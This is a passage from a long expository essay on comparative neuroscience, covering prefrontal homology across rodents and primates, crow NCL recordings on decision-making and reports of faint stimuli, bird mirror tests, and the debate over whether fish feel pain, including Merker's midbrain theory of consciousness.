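| Anterior cingulate (Cg1) | Front part of the midcingulate cortex | 24 |
| Prelimbic | Pregenual anterior cingulate cortex | 32 |
| Infralimbic | Subgenual anterior cingulate cortex | 25 |

Rotating three points is weak evidence, but the wiring supports the proposal. In a 2016 study described in Izquierdo's *A Cross-Species Analysis of Prefrontal Cortex Homology* (2024), Sarah Heilbronner and colleagues traced fibres from the frontal cortex to the striatum in rats and macaques. The fibres ended in largely similar patterns, and those from rat area 25 were most like those from monkey area 25. Macaque areas 24, 25 and 32 also lack a granular layer, so the match is consistent with the cell layers.

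Marie Carlén, a neuroscientist at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, replied to the stricter view in a 2017 review in *Science*. Carlén argued that no single criterion, whether a granular layer or input from one thalamic nucleus, can define the prefrontal cortex across species, and defended studying it in mice, using whole-brain maps of connections, cell types and activity. Izquierdo takes a similar position, writing that rodents "undisputedly" lack a prefrontal cortex by cell layers alone, but that other criteria, such as connections, gene activity and behaviour, allow better comparisons.

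The two sides agree on most of the anatomy. Rodents have frontal areas without a granular layer, which resemble similar areas in primates, but they have no granular frontal cortex. The two sides disagree partly about whether "prefrontal" should include the areas without that layer, and researchers use the word inconsistently. When Laubach and colleagues surveyed 38 specialists, only 8 of the 32 who worked with rodents counted the prelimbic area as part of the anterior cingulate cortex, although anatomists who study that region classify it there.

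The rest of the dispute is about whether any rodent area can stand in for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Banich, Haber and Robbins (2024), in *Pathways Forward Toward an Understanding of Frontal Lobe Function*, report that most participants at an expert meeting supported the classical view. These participants saw obvious rodent counterparts for the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, the prelimbic and infralimbic areas and parts of the anterior cingulate, but no clear ones for the dorsolateral, ventrolateral and frontopolar cortex. One group of contributors argued that the inner wall of the rodent's frontal lobe might contain precursors of the dorsolateral cortex, but Banich and colleagues considered this controversial and said it needed much more evidence.

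Many studies of disease still treat the rodent medial prefrontal cortex as equivalent to the human dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. *Prefrontal spine loss in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2026 review, says that the dorsolateral cortex has no clear homologue in rodents, but then calls the medial prefrontal cortex its rodent homologue, based on structural and functional comparisons. It compares the loss of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where neurons receive signals, in the two regions. If the medial cortex corresponds to the human cingulate region instead, a drug that restores spines there in mice has been tested on the wrong area for the memory problems of schizophrenia. The drug might still work, because neurons in many areas lose spines for similar reasons, but that would not depend on the two areas being homologous.

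*Comparative transcriptomic rhythms in the mouse and human prefrontal cortex* (2025) compares the mouse's medial prefrontal cortex with the human anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. It notes that the mouse region's layers are most like those of the anterior cingulate, while some of its activity during memory tasks resembles that of the dorsolateral cortex. On the memory tasks alone, the mouse region would count as an analogue of the dorsolateral cortex, just as the crow's NCL is an analogue of the prefrontal cortex.

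Rodent models of anxiety have a firmer basis, since many concern the cingulate region itself. *The role of the anterior cingulate cortex in anxiety control*, an August 2026 review, reports that rodents and primates share the region's basic cell layers and its extensive links with areas that regulate emotion and the body, though its large-scale connections differ in important ways. However, Banich and colleagues mention cases in which a rodent area and a primate area appeared homologous but did different things, or did the same thing in different ways. Macaques are structurally the best model of the human prefrontal cortex, but researchers can't use them in the numbers that drug discovery requires. Banich and colleagues suggest marmosets as a compromise.

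## Evidence from behaviour and nerve-cell recordings in birds

Crows and monkeys can learn many of the same tasks, and during these tasks neurons in the crow's nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) behave much like neurons in the monkey's frontal cortex. This similarity does not make the two areas homologous, just as similar results on memory tasks do not make a mouse's frontal areas homologous to a human's.

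Similar function is enough for analogy, but it counts towards homology only when other evidence also supports homology, because a task often determines how a structure must work to perform it. An animal that must remember a signal for two seconds needs some trace in its brain that lasts two seconds after the signal ends, so finding such a trace in both a crow and a monkey is weak evidence about their common ancestor. A shared peculiarity that the task did not require would be stronger evidence, by Remane's criterion of special detail.

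### The NCL and the prefrontal cortex

Researchers began to compare the back of the bird's nidopallium with the prefrontal cortex after experiments that damaged the bird region. In the early 1980s in Copenhagen, Jesper Mogensen and Ivan Divac destroyed part of it in pigeons. The birds then did poorly at delayed alternation, a task in which an animal has to remember which side it chose last time and choose the other. Monkeys with prefrontal damage have trouble with the same task.

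Divac and colleagues also found that the region is rich in dopamine. In mammals, dopamine fibres from the midbrain supply the prefrontal cortex, and working memory depends on them. Monkeys that had lost most of the dopamine there did almost as badly at delayed alternation as monkeys without that cortex. In pigeons, Bettina Diekamp, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the NCL, and the birds struggled when the experimenters reversed which of two signals earned a reward. But dopamine alone is weak evidence that the NCL matches the prefrontal cortex, because the fibres that release it also end densely in the striatum.

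In 2002 Diekamp's team recorded from single NCL neurons in pigeons that had to remember a signal before responding. Some neurons kept firing through the delay, as neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex do. Researchers found similar NCL neurons in crows that responded to particular numbers. In their experiment, as described in Nautilus, crows saw an image of one to five dots and, after a short delay, another image. They had to peck if the numbers matched and do nothing if they did not. The researchers varied the size and position of the dots so that the birds could not just compare pictures.

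Drugs can briefly silence a brain region without destroying it. *Neural correlates of appetitive extinction learning* (Behroozi, Sadraee and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on extinction, in which an animal learns that a signal no longer brings a reward. Researchers injected pigeons' brains with tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons firing, or with AP5, which blocks a receptor important for learning. The results suggest that the NCL helps pigeons store what they learn in extinction and link it to the setting where they learned it. The hippocampus and the amygdala also take part, as they do in mammals.

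Behroozi and colleagues scanned eight awake pigeons with functional MRI. The birds had learned to open their beaks for water when they saw one colour and to keep them closed for another. A day later, the researchers withheld the water. In the first half of that session, the part of the left NCL that receives visual signals and touch signals from the beak was more active when the once-rewarded colour appeared, even on trials in which the bird did not respond. In the second half, the researchers found no active cluster in the NCL.

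The NCL has functions besides memory. When pigeons sorted images, many NCL neurons fired according to which way the bird moved to make its choice, or whether it was then rewarded or punished. In crows that had learned to call on cue, NCL activity predicted whether the bird was about to call. A researcher who finds an NCL neuron that fires when a crow sees something therefore has to rule out these other functions as explanations.

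### Why most researchers call the likeness convergent

Most of the evidence on ancestry counts against homology between the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) and the prefrontal cortex. The NCL lies at the back of the forebrain and the prefrontal cortex at the front, and in the four-part model they grow from different embryonic regions. Most nidopallial neurons have only weak matches in mice, and the NCL lacks both layers and columns. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes the NCL as a "functional analogue" of the prefrontal cortex, which is the usual view among researchers who study it.

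Many specialists see no clear rodent counterpart of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the area best known for working memory. If that area arose in the line leading to primates, the common ancestor of crows and humans cannot have had it, and the NCL cannot be homologous to it as an area, whichever account of the DVR is right.

Under Karten's hypothesis, birds and mammals could have built separate association areas from homologous neurons, if neurons in the nidopallium and in cortical layers 2 and 3 descend from the same ancestral cells. The likeness between these areas could also be partly inherited through the regions they work with. Behroozi and colleagues suggest that early land vertebrates already had a simple forebrain network for extinction learning, to which birds and mammals each added systems of their own. The hippocampus and striatum would belong to the old network, and the NCL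 and prefrontal cortex could be later additions.

### Crows judging moving dots

In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen compared decisions in crows and primates using a standard test from research on monkeys. The crows performed the test accurately and twice as fast as primates, according to The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026).

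In the test, an animal watches a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and has to report the shared direction. Петрова (2026), in *Вороны приняли решение быстрее людей и макак* ("Crows decided faster than people and macaques"), summarises the earlier findings in macaques. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, fired faster and faster until their activity reached a certain level, and then the monkey answered. The activity rose faster when a larger share of the dots moved together.

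Researchers explain this with a model of accumulating evidence. At each moment the display gives a noisy hint of one direction or the other, and the brain keeps a running total. The animal answers when the total reaches a threshold for either direction. The weaker the motion, the more slowly the total tends to move toward the correct threshold, so the animal answers later and makes more mistakes. If the dots carry no information, the average time to a decision is proportional to the square of the threshold. Halving the threshold then cuts that time to a quarter, but it also leads to more mistakes when the motion is weak.

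Schmidbauer and Nieder tested two male carrion crows, aged nine and ten. *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that each had more than 100 training sessions before the main experiment. The dots moved mainly left or right on some trials and mainly up or down on others. The crow pecked a target on the matching side of a touchscreen whenever it was ready, and a correct peck earned a mealworm. The share of dots moving together was 3, 9, 27 or 81%, or zero on control trials, which had no correct answer.

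The crows answered correctly on about 75% of trials overall and on 99% when 81% of the dots moved together. When only 3% moved together, they chose correctly 56 to 57% of the time, according to Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026). Their decisions took 235 milliseconds on average. Петрова gives ranges of 410 to 600 milliseconds for macaques and 450 to 820 for people working at their own pace. These figures come from separate experiments, so differences in training, display or way of answering may account for part of the gap.

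The crows hardly slowed down when the task became harder. They averaged 254 milliseconds when all the dots moved at random, 19 more than their overall average. In a model of accumulating evidence, decisions take longer when the evidence is weak, but the difference can be small if the threshold for deciding is low. *Neurons in the Crow NCL Accumulate Evidence During Rapid Decision-Making* (Schmidbauer, 2026) reports that such a model described the crows' behaviour well. The crows may therefore be fast partly because they act on less evidence than a monkey does. Schmidbauer and Nieder themselves point to the dense packing of neurons in the bird pallium, fast vision, and natural selection for quick visual control of movement. In Cockerill's report, Nieder gives steering in flight and aiming the beak at food as examples of such control.

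After training, the researchers implanted electrodes and recorded 248 NCL neurons while the crows did the task again. Some neurons fired more for one direction and others for the opposite one. The activity of the two groups began to differ 70 milliseconds after the dots appeared, about 170 milliseconds before the peck. On trials where the crow chose wrongly, and on trials with random dots, the difference matched the bird's choice and not the movement on the screen.

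As in monkeys, nerve-cell activity rose faster when more dots moved together. It rose more steeply on quick trials than on slow ones, but reached roughly the same level in both about 50 milliseconds before the peck. The small differences in that level were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that this threshold is mostly stable, though things like the bird's confidence might shift it slightly.

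In monkeys, the speed of the rise increases linearly with the share of dots moving together, but in crows it increases logarithmically, so going from 3 to 9% makes about as much difference as going from 27 to 81%. A shared detail of this kind could have supported homology. This difference is only slight evidence against common descent, because a lineage could have altered a mechanism it inherited.

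The activity in the NCL also resembles the classic recordings from the monkey's parietal cortex, although the NCL is supposed to correspond to the prefrontal cortex. Neurons in several areas of the monkey's cortex, including the prefrontal cortex, have activity that builds up before a decision, so such activity in the NCL cannot identify a single counterpart. It also doesn't prove that the NCL makes the decision. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues silenced the lateral intraparietal area, a parietal area with this kind of activity, and the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before. Schmidbauer and Nieder recorded from the NCL in only two birds and did not silence it.

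Accounts of the study differ on what it implies for evolution. Daily Baltic presents it as evidence that birds and mammals arrived at the same solution independently. Schmidbauer's conference abstract describes the principles of decision-making as "conserved" across distant vertebrates, a word biologists often use for inherited features. The recordings fit either interpretation. Adding up noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold is a good way to make decisions, and natural selection could have produced it more than once. Testing turtles or newts in the same way could help show whether the common ancestor of birds and mammals is likely to have made decisions this way too.

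### Crows reporting a faint square

A crow might judge the dots correctly without any experience of seeing them. Nieder's laboratory had already looked for signs of experience in a 2020 study, *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, by Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert. They showed crows a square so faint that the birds sometimes reported it and sometimes did not. Because the square was the same in both kinds of trial, it could not explain any difference in brain activity between them. Researchers had used this method in monkeys and people.

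Wagener and Nieder give the details of the task in their later paper, *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*. Two hand-raised male carrion crows, each a year old, worked in a dark chamber. Each trial went like this:

1. The crow started the trial by facing the screen and holding its head still. A light barrier detected any movement.
2. After 0.6 seconds of darkness, a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds on half of the trials. On the other half the screen stayed black.
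3. The screen stayed black for another 2.5 seconds.
4. A red or blue square then told the crow how to answer.

The same colour required opposite responses depending on what had come before.

| What the screen had shown | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square | Nod | Hold still |
| Nothing | Hold still | Nod |

During the delay, a crow that had seen the square could not know whether it would have to nod or hold still, so activity in that period could not be preparation for the movement, as Güntürkün (2021) also stresses in *The conscious crow*. The researchers adjusted the squares' brightness for each bird. The crows answered "yes" to the two faintest squares about half of the time and to the two brightest nearly always.

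Over about 41,000 trials, the researchers recorded 480 NCL neurons, 174 in one crow and 306 in the other. Of these, 262 responded differently to a bright square and to an empty screen. Their activity depended mainly on the square's brightness early in the trial but later predicted the crow's report. When a crow reported a square that had not appeared, the delay neurons tended to fire as they did when it correctly reported one.

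Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert call this activity a marker of consciousness in birds. They leave open whether its basis arose before mammals did or separately in birds. Nieder describes the same two possibilities in the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds’ brains for the first time*, which places the common ancestor of birds and mammals 320 million years ago. The experiment cannot settle the question because the areas being compared are probably only analogous.

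### Neurons that signal absence

Most researchers had assumed that certain neurons become active when an animal sees something and stay at rest when it sees nothing. Wagener and Nieder tested this on the 2020 recordings. They looked for neurons whose activity on trials with a faint stimulus differed depending on whether the bird reported seeing it, and grouped them by the report for which they fired more.

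| Period | Neurons examined | Activity followed the report | Fired more for "yes" | Fired more for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the time of the square | 155 | 21 | 3 | 17 |
| Delay | 165 | 47 | 19 | 28 |

Wagener and Nieder could assign all but one of the 21 early neurons to one of the two groups. About eight neurons in each period would have passed the statistical test by chance, so the result for the delay is much more secure than the early one. "Yes" neurons began to respond about 179 milliseconds after a bright square appeared, while "No" neurons took about 408 milliseconds on empty trials. Wagener and Nieder suggest that the brain can time its response to a visible event more precisely than its response to a missing one.

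Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's activity followed the crow's report. For a "yes" neuron, it is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial when the crow said "yes" to a faint square than on a random trial when it said "no" to one. For a "no" neuron, the comparison is reversed. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's activity carries no information about the report, and 1 means that it predicts the report perfectly. During the delay, the average was 0.64 for "yes" neurons and 0.65 for "no" neurons.

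These averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the neurons for differing on exactly these trials. Comparing false alarms with correct "no" answers on trials with no square is a fairer test, because the researchers did not use false alarms to pick the neurons. In that comparison, the averages were only 0.54 and 0.56. Both were significantly above chance, but a single neuron predicted the crow's report only slightly better than a coin toss.

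Groups of neurons gave better results than single neurons. The researchers trained software on the firing of groups during faint trials, then used it to distinguish trials with a bright square from trials with no square. It was most accurate shortly after the square appeared and again towards the end of the delay.

The "no" neurons may result from training. In this task, the crows could earn food by answering "nothing", and they practised doing so many thousands of times. Wagener and Nieder agree that absence had become a category for the birds. They compare the "no" neurons with neurons in crows and monkeys that respond to the number zero, and they cite a model in which ordinary reward learning turns unselective neurons into category neurons. If learning produced these neurons, they may represent the judgement that no square appeared rather than an experience of absence. Wagener and Nieder's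 evidence also comes from the same two birds and the same recordings as the 2020 result, so it does not replicate that result.

### Separating the report from the experience

The coloured cue rules out planned movement, but the neurons could still be holding a decision in memory. Once the square has gone, a crow can decide "yes" or "no" and remember that answer until the cue shows how to give it. Some NCL neurons hold information through a delay, so researchers should expect to find the answer there whether or not the bird experienced anything. The timing also fits this explanation, because the neurons' information about the report rose towards the end of the delay, just before the crow needed it.

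Even a simple device would produce the main result, activity that follows the report and not the stimulus. Suppose a light sensor has random noise, a threshold, and a memory that stores "yes" when the signal exceeds the threshold. Near the threshold, the noise would sometimes push the same faint light over it and sometimes not. The stored answer would match the device's report each time, even on a false alarm. Few people would conclude that the device sees anything. A crow's brain is far more complex, but activity that follows the report does not by itself distinguish the crow from the device.

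Wagener and Nieder reply that in monkeys, some neurons follow what the animal apparently perceives even when it does not have to report anything, so their activity cannot merely be a stored answer. This is a good reply for monkeys, but the crow experiment always required a report in the end, and nobody has shown that the crow's neurons would behave the same way without one.

Güntürkün argues that researchers already treat this pattern as a sign of visual consciousness in humans and other primates, and should apply the same standard to crows. The argument works well against anyone who accepts the evidence for monkeys and rejects it for birds, but is less persuasive to someone who doubts both. Researchers could connect the pattern to experience in people because the participants could say what they had seen, whereas a crow nods because nodding has earned it food.

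The effects of brain damage give a reason to distinguish detecting a stimulus from reporting it. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to objects there far more accurately than chance. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with similar damage in the 1990s. Like the human patients, the monkeys could reach for a light in the affected part of the field, but when the researchers gave them a way to report an empty screen, they reported one when that same light appeared.

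The crow data show no such split, because the task has only one kind of answer. An experimenter could add another. For example, after a crow reported no square, it could be rewarded for pecking where a faint square had been. If it still pecked in the right place, its report would reflect something narrower than detection. Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues published a related test on macaques in 2021. They found tasks in which people respond in opposite ways to a visible signal and to one too brief for them to notice, and then found the same reversal in the monkeys. A similar reversal in crows would be harder to explain by memory alone, since a stored answer gives no reason for the behaviour to reverse.

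The recordings by Nieder's team are also limited to the NCL. Maldarelli and Güntürkün point out that researchers do not know how activity in the rest of the crow's brain differs between when it reports a square and when it misses one. They add that nobody has yet tested birds with binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and a person's experience switches between the two.

### Pigeons and an ambiguous display

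Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe a related experiment, published by Vetter and colleagues in 2000, in which pigeons watched a single display of flashing spots of light that people can see as moving either sideways or up and down. The spots don't actually move, and the display favours neither direction. The pigeons reported the direction of movement, and their answers alternated between the two over time.

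People who watch such a display see it switch between interpretations, although the display itself stays the same. If pigeons' answers switch too, their visual systems probably also settle on one interpretation at a time. Maldarelli and Güntürkün go further and conclude that the interpretations compete for access to the bird's consciousness.

An ambiguous display has no correct answer, so pigeons get no clear feedback and may alternate between two responses out of habit. Experimenters can check for this by mixing in displays with real movement, where the answers should match the movement shown, and by testing whether the switches come at the irregular intervals typical of human perception. Even if the pigeons pass both checks, their brains could switch between two interpretations of the display without any experience accompanying the switch. Researchers have found similar switching in animals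 from primates to insects, so anyone who takes it as a sign of experience in pigeons has to explain why it would not be one in insects.

### Magpies, roosters and mirrors

Researchers use the mirror test to check whether an animal recognises itself. An experimenter lets the animal get used to a mirror, then puts a coloured mark somewhere it cannot see directly. The animal passes if it uses the mirror to find the mark and touches that spot on its own body. Chimpanzees, orangutans, elephants and dolphins have passed, and so has a small fish, the cleaner wrasse.

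In 2008 Helmut Prior, Ariane Schwarz and Onur Güntürkün reported that magpies could pass the mirror test. They stuck a coloured dot on the birds' throat feathers, and some magpies tried to scratch it off when they had a mirror. The researchers also used black dots, which do not show on black feathers, to check that the birds were not just feeling the sticker.

In 2020 Manuel Soler and colleagues in Spain repeated the magpie experiment and found no evidence of self-recognition. The same group had earlier tested jackdaws, which reacted to stickers even without a mirror, possibly because they could feel them. Katharina Brecht, Nieder and a colleague tested carrion crows, the species used in the experiments on faint squares, and the crows failed. Maldarelli and Güntürkün list many other failures among corvids and only one further success, by Indian house crows.

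Maldarelli and Güntürkün reply that the mirror test misses abilities that some species have. Carrion crows and ravens preen in front of a mirror and seem to check whether the image moves when they do. Psychologists treat this behaviour as an early stage of self-awareness in human infants. Human results also vary widely. In one study, only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 to 72 months passed, whereas 60 to 85% of Western middle-class children pass at 20 months. The Kenyan children were surely aware of themselves, so failing the test is poor evidence that an animal lacks self-awareness.

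Researchers have therefore designed mirror tests around things birds already do. A rooster that sees a bird of prey usually calls to warn other chickens, but keeps quiet when alone. Hillemacher and colleagues (2023) put a rooster in an arena with a divider and moved the shadow of a bird of prey across the ceiling. With a transparent divider, the rooster called when it could see another chicken and stayed silent when alone. With a mirror, it stayed silent, even when another chicken was hidden behind the mirror.

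Pigeons similarly become more active and show more signs of stress when they see a rival for food behind glass than when they see their own reflection. They can also tell a live video of themselves from a recording, and their responses changed steadily as experimenters increased the video's delay from one to seven seconds.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün take these results as strong signs that the birds know the image is not another member of their species. A simpler explanation is that a reflection doesn't behave enough like a companion. It moves in exact time with the bird and never calls, so a rooster may not treat it as a bird to warn. Under either explanation, the bird could notice that the image copies its movements without recognising itself.

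Self-recognition is a different ability from the one tested in the faint-square task. Wagener and Nieder note that reporting a square requires awareness of the square but not of oneself. A carrion crow could experience the grey square and still fail to connect the bird in the mirror with its own body. A magpie that scratched at a sticker would have shown that it could match an image to its body, but not necessarily that it experienced anything while doing so.

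## What a matched structure shows about subjective experience

A crow that nods at a faint square may or may not experience the square, and its behaviour has not shown which. Brain anatomy seems to offer a way round this problem, because an anatomist does not need the crow to report anything. If researchers knew which part of the human brain produces experience, they could look for the same part in a crow or a trout. The argument runs like this:

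1. In humans, a certain brain structure produces experience of some kind.
2. The animal has a homologue of that structure.
3. So the animal probably has that kind of experience.

People also run it in the negative:

1. In humans, experience requires a certain brain structure.
2. The animal has no homologue of it.
3. So the animal probably has no experience.

### From structure to experience

The positive version needs a structure that is sufficient, or nearly so, for experience in humans, while the negative version needs one that is necessary. Damage to certain cell groups in the brainstem can put a person in a coma, so those groups are necessary for waking experience. But they may only switch on other parts of the brain that produce the experience, in which case finding them in a trout would show little more than that trout wake and sleep.

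Doctors can learn from brain damage which structures human experience doesn't need. It is much harder to learn which structures are enough for experience, because no patient has only one working structure. The argument that an animal has experience because it has a matching structure therefore starts from a weaker premise than it seems to.

Inferring experience from a matched structure also assumes that the structure still does the same job. Homology doesn't guarantee this. Two bones in the human middle ear, for example, were once part of a jaw joint. Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, thinks the assumption is still a good rule for nervous systems. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (Key, 2016), he gives three examples that hold from fish to humans. Smell depends on small clusters of connections in the olfactory bulb, turning towards something seen depends on the layered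 tectum of the midbrain, and locomotion depends on circuits in the spinal cord that generate a rhythm.

Georg Striedter replied that the same region can matter much more in one species than in another. A fish can swim without its forebrain, but a primate with a damaged motor cortex is paralysed. Key (2016), in *Going beyond just-so stories*, answers that the circuits that produce rhythmic movement have stayed much the same in all vertebrates, and that even a dog or cat with a severed spinal cord can make stepping movements if a harness holds it up. Both points can be right, because the old circuits kept their function and primates also came to depend on the cortex to control them. If pain has a similar history, humans may now need their cortex to feel it, although their fish-like ancestors did not.

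A different structure might also perform the same function. Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, uses the analogy of vision, which many animals have with completely different receptors and nervous systems. Edelman (2016), in *Leaving the door open for fish pain*, cites the camera-like eye, which evolved more than once, and suggests that pain in fish could depend on structures that are analogous to the mammalian ones without being homologous. However, a researcher can find out whether an octopus sees by testing whether it can tell two shapes apart, and there is no equally direct test for pain. The evolution of eyes shows that different structures can come to perform the same function, but not that this happened with pain in fish.

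The positive argument works best for mammals, because researchers can check whether the matched structures function alike. Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain*, points out that other mammals share the core human pain regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. People with damage there sometimes say that they feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. Other mammals with such damage still react to a painful stimulus but stop avoiding the place where they received it. This is better evidence than an anatomical match alone, and no one has similar evidence for the disputed parts of the bird pallium.

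### Do fish feel pain?

Fish have been the main test of the negative argument. They have no neocortex, and many specialists doubt that any part of their pallium corresponds to it. Yet they swim away from electric shocks, breathe faster after an injury, and can learn to leave a chamber when a light signals a coming shock. Morphine weakens some of their reactions to harmful stimuli.

Key (2015), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, argues that none of this requires pain. He separates pain, which is a feeling, from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus, which can occur without any feeling. A person with a completely severed spinal cord still pulls a leg away from such a stimulus without feeling it. Fish that have lost their forebrain escape a shock as quickly as other fish and are just as hard to net, so the escape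 circuits must lie lower in the nervous system. A painkiller can act on those circuits too, so a weaker reaction need not mean less pain. Key adds that fish with an amputated tail fin keep swimming against a current, whereas an animal in pain should protect the injury.

A fish that stops using its tail in a current drifts away, so continuing to swim is poor evidence that the tail doesn't hurt. Fish without a forebrain still escape, but Key reports that they are slower to learn that the light predicts the shock, which suggests that this learning is more than a reflex. Their escape counts against pain only if pain needs a forebrain, which is disputed.

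Key's evidence on that point comes from rats. Rats shake and lick a paw injected with dilute formalin, and morphine reduces this behaviour. When researchers disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, rats still shake and lick the paw, but morphine no longer reduces the behaviour. Key infers that morphine works on the feeling of pain and that the feeling arises in the forebrain. This is a reasonable reading for rats, but it leaves open whether the midbrain does more in fish, where no large cortex has taken over its role, than it does in rats.

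The rest of Key's case is anatomical. He asks which features of the human cortex make the feeling of pain possible, then looks for them in fish. His list includes separate areas for different senses, maps of the body surface, layers, columns, and strong two-way connections between areas. He concludes that fish lack the necessary architecture.

#### The objection from birds

Dinets (2016), in *No cortex, no cry*, objects that by this reasoning crows and parrots would be mindless machines too, since they have no cortex either. He compares the reasoning to arguing that crickets must be deaf because they have no human-like ears. Segner (2016), in *Why babies do not feel pain*, also uses birds to argue that structure and function are less tightly linked than Key supposes.

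Key replies that he never claimed pain needs a human cortex. He claimed only that a vertebrate needs certain features of organisation to feel pain, and that having them isn't sufficient. In 2015 he concluded that birds, like mammals, have the required architecture. The following year he wrote, slightly more cautiously, that birds appear to have some of the features. He also cites experiments on hearing. When a mouse or monkey calls, its motor cortex sends a signal that quietens the auditory cortex. A similar arrangement in the songbird pallium helps the birds learn their songs.

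The reply answers the objection to Key's argument but changes the argument. If birds qualify because their pallium is organised like cortex, whether or not they inherited that organisation, then homology has no part in the test. The dispute is then about which features of organisation matter, and Key's list is open to doubt. Nieder's team found activity in the crow's NCL that followed the birds' reports, and the NCL lacks two features on that list, layers and columns. If that activity does reflect experience, at least part of the machinery behind experience can work without them.

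#### Two meanings of "necessary"

Shriver accepts that parts of the human cortex are necessary for pain in the sense that if a surgeon suddenly silenced a person's insula, that person might be unable to find anything painful for a while. But the negative argument depends on the stronger claim that no human could ever feel pain without that region, and Shriver thinks the evidence from brain damage counts against this claim.

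Two studies, from 2013 and 2015, described patients with extensive damage to the insula on both sides of the brain who still reported pain. Key objected that some insular tissue might have survived and that the researchers had not scanned the patients to check whether it was active. Shriver answers with a 2009 study by Christopher Starr and colleagues, who scanned patients with damage to the insula on one side while applying a painful stimulus to the opposite side of the body. The patients reported both the sensation and its unpleasantness, but the researchers detected no activity in either insula. The dorsolateral prefrontal and somatosensory cortex were more active than usual, so other regions may have taken over the insula's role.

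Older reports describe patients who stopped minding pain after damage to the insula on only one side, less damage than the later patients had. Shriver suggests that brains may differ in how well they reorganise. According to the University of Texas at Arlington's news service (UTA, 2021), philosophers there also draw on patients with brain injuries in a later paper, and conclude that the lack of particular cortical regions does not definitively prove that fish feel no pain.

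These patients still had most of their cortex, however, and the regions that seem to have compensated were cortical. Key can say that pain needs some cortex, or something organised like it, even if it needs no particular piece. Shriver has no patient who refutes this and argues instead from behaviour. The best test of pain in laboratory mammals is whether the animal learns to avoid a place where something hurt it, and birds, reptiles and fish can all learn this. If the cortex gave mammals a feeling that fish lack, we would expect mammals to respond differently to injury, and Shriver knows of no such difference.

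That argument assumes that experience affects behaviour. Key replies that complicated behaviour does not need experience. A rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can learn to hold a leg in the position that prevents a shock, and people show some learned changes in their response to pain without being aware of what they have learned. These findings are a fair reason not to rely on any single test. But Key treats avoidance learning as part of the evidence that rats feel pain, and discounts it in fish mainly because of their anatomy. If anatomy decides whether behaviour counts as evidence, fish behaviour could never count against his theory.

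The two sides may also mean different things by pain. Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, agrees with Key that fish do not feel pain but allows that circuits below the cortex might support a raw, immediate kind of experience. He thinks the cortex is clearly necessary only for pain that the sufferer explicitly knows about. People concerned about the welfare of caught fish would probably care about the raw kind too.

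Most of the published replies disagreed with Key, who answered that "science does not prevail by popular opinion". Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, thought that both sides had overstated their cases. Key's argument from the missing neocortex seems too weak to show that fish feel nothing, but its failure is not evidence that they feel something.

### The case for the midbrain

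Key complained that his critics pointed to "other brain regions" without describing a circuit that could do the cortex's job. When the economist Yew-Kwang Ng remarked that jet aeroplanes fly without propellers, Key asked what the "propeller" in the brainstem was and how it could do the same job as the "jet engine" in the cortex. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker had proposed a brainstem mechanism nine years earlier, in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007).

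Merker starts from the problem that every moving animal must decide which need is most urgent, which target to go for, and which movement to make. These choices depend on one another. For example, the nearest berry is the best target only if the animal is hungry and in a good position to reach it. A brain can save effort by bringing all three choices into one shared space, where they can influence each other in real time. Merker suggests that this space works like a simulation, in which a model of the body moves through a model of the world around a single point of view. He argues that an animal with this arrangement is conscious, even if its model world contains nothing but moving blobs.

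He places the arrangement in the roof of the midbrain. The superior colliculus, the mammalian version of the tectum, has layered maps of the animal's surroundings. The periaqueductal grey, just beneath it, takes part in fear, aggression, pain and other urgent states. The substantia nigra supplies signals about which action to take.

If Merker is right, the positive argument becomes much easier to apply, because few anatomists doubt that the tectum is homologous throughout the vertebrates. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* points out that virtually all vertebrates would then have what Merker calls primary consciousness, and Merker himself asks whether a lamprey could be conscious. But neuroscientists disagree about how important the midbrain is for human experience, whereas most accept that the cortex is important and argue about what matches it in a bird.

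#### Evidence from brains without a cortex

Merker draws on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurologist Herbert Jasper, who summarised 750 operations for epilepsy in 1954. The patients had only a local anaesthetic, so they could talk while the surgeons worked. The surgeons removed large pieces of cortex, and the patients lost certain abilities but never consciousness. Stimulating the cortex set off nearly every kind of seizure, but not the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person goes blank for a few seconds and then carries on. Penfield and Jasper concluded that the key mechanism of consciousness lay in the upper brainstem.

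Animals can also do a great deal without a cortex. Rats that have lost their cortex can still stand, climb, swim, groom, play and mate, and a casual observer might not notice anything wrong with them. Females that lost it as newborns can raise pups, though less skilfully than other rats. Cats that lost it in infancy can learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze.

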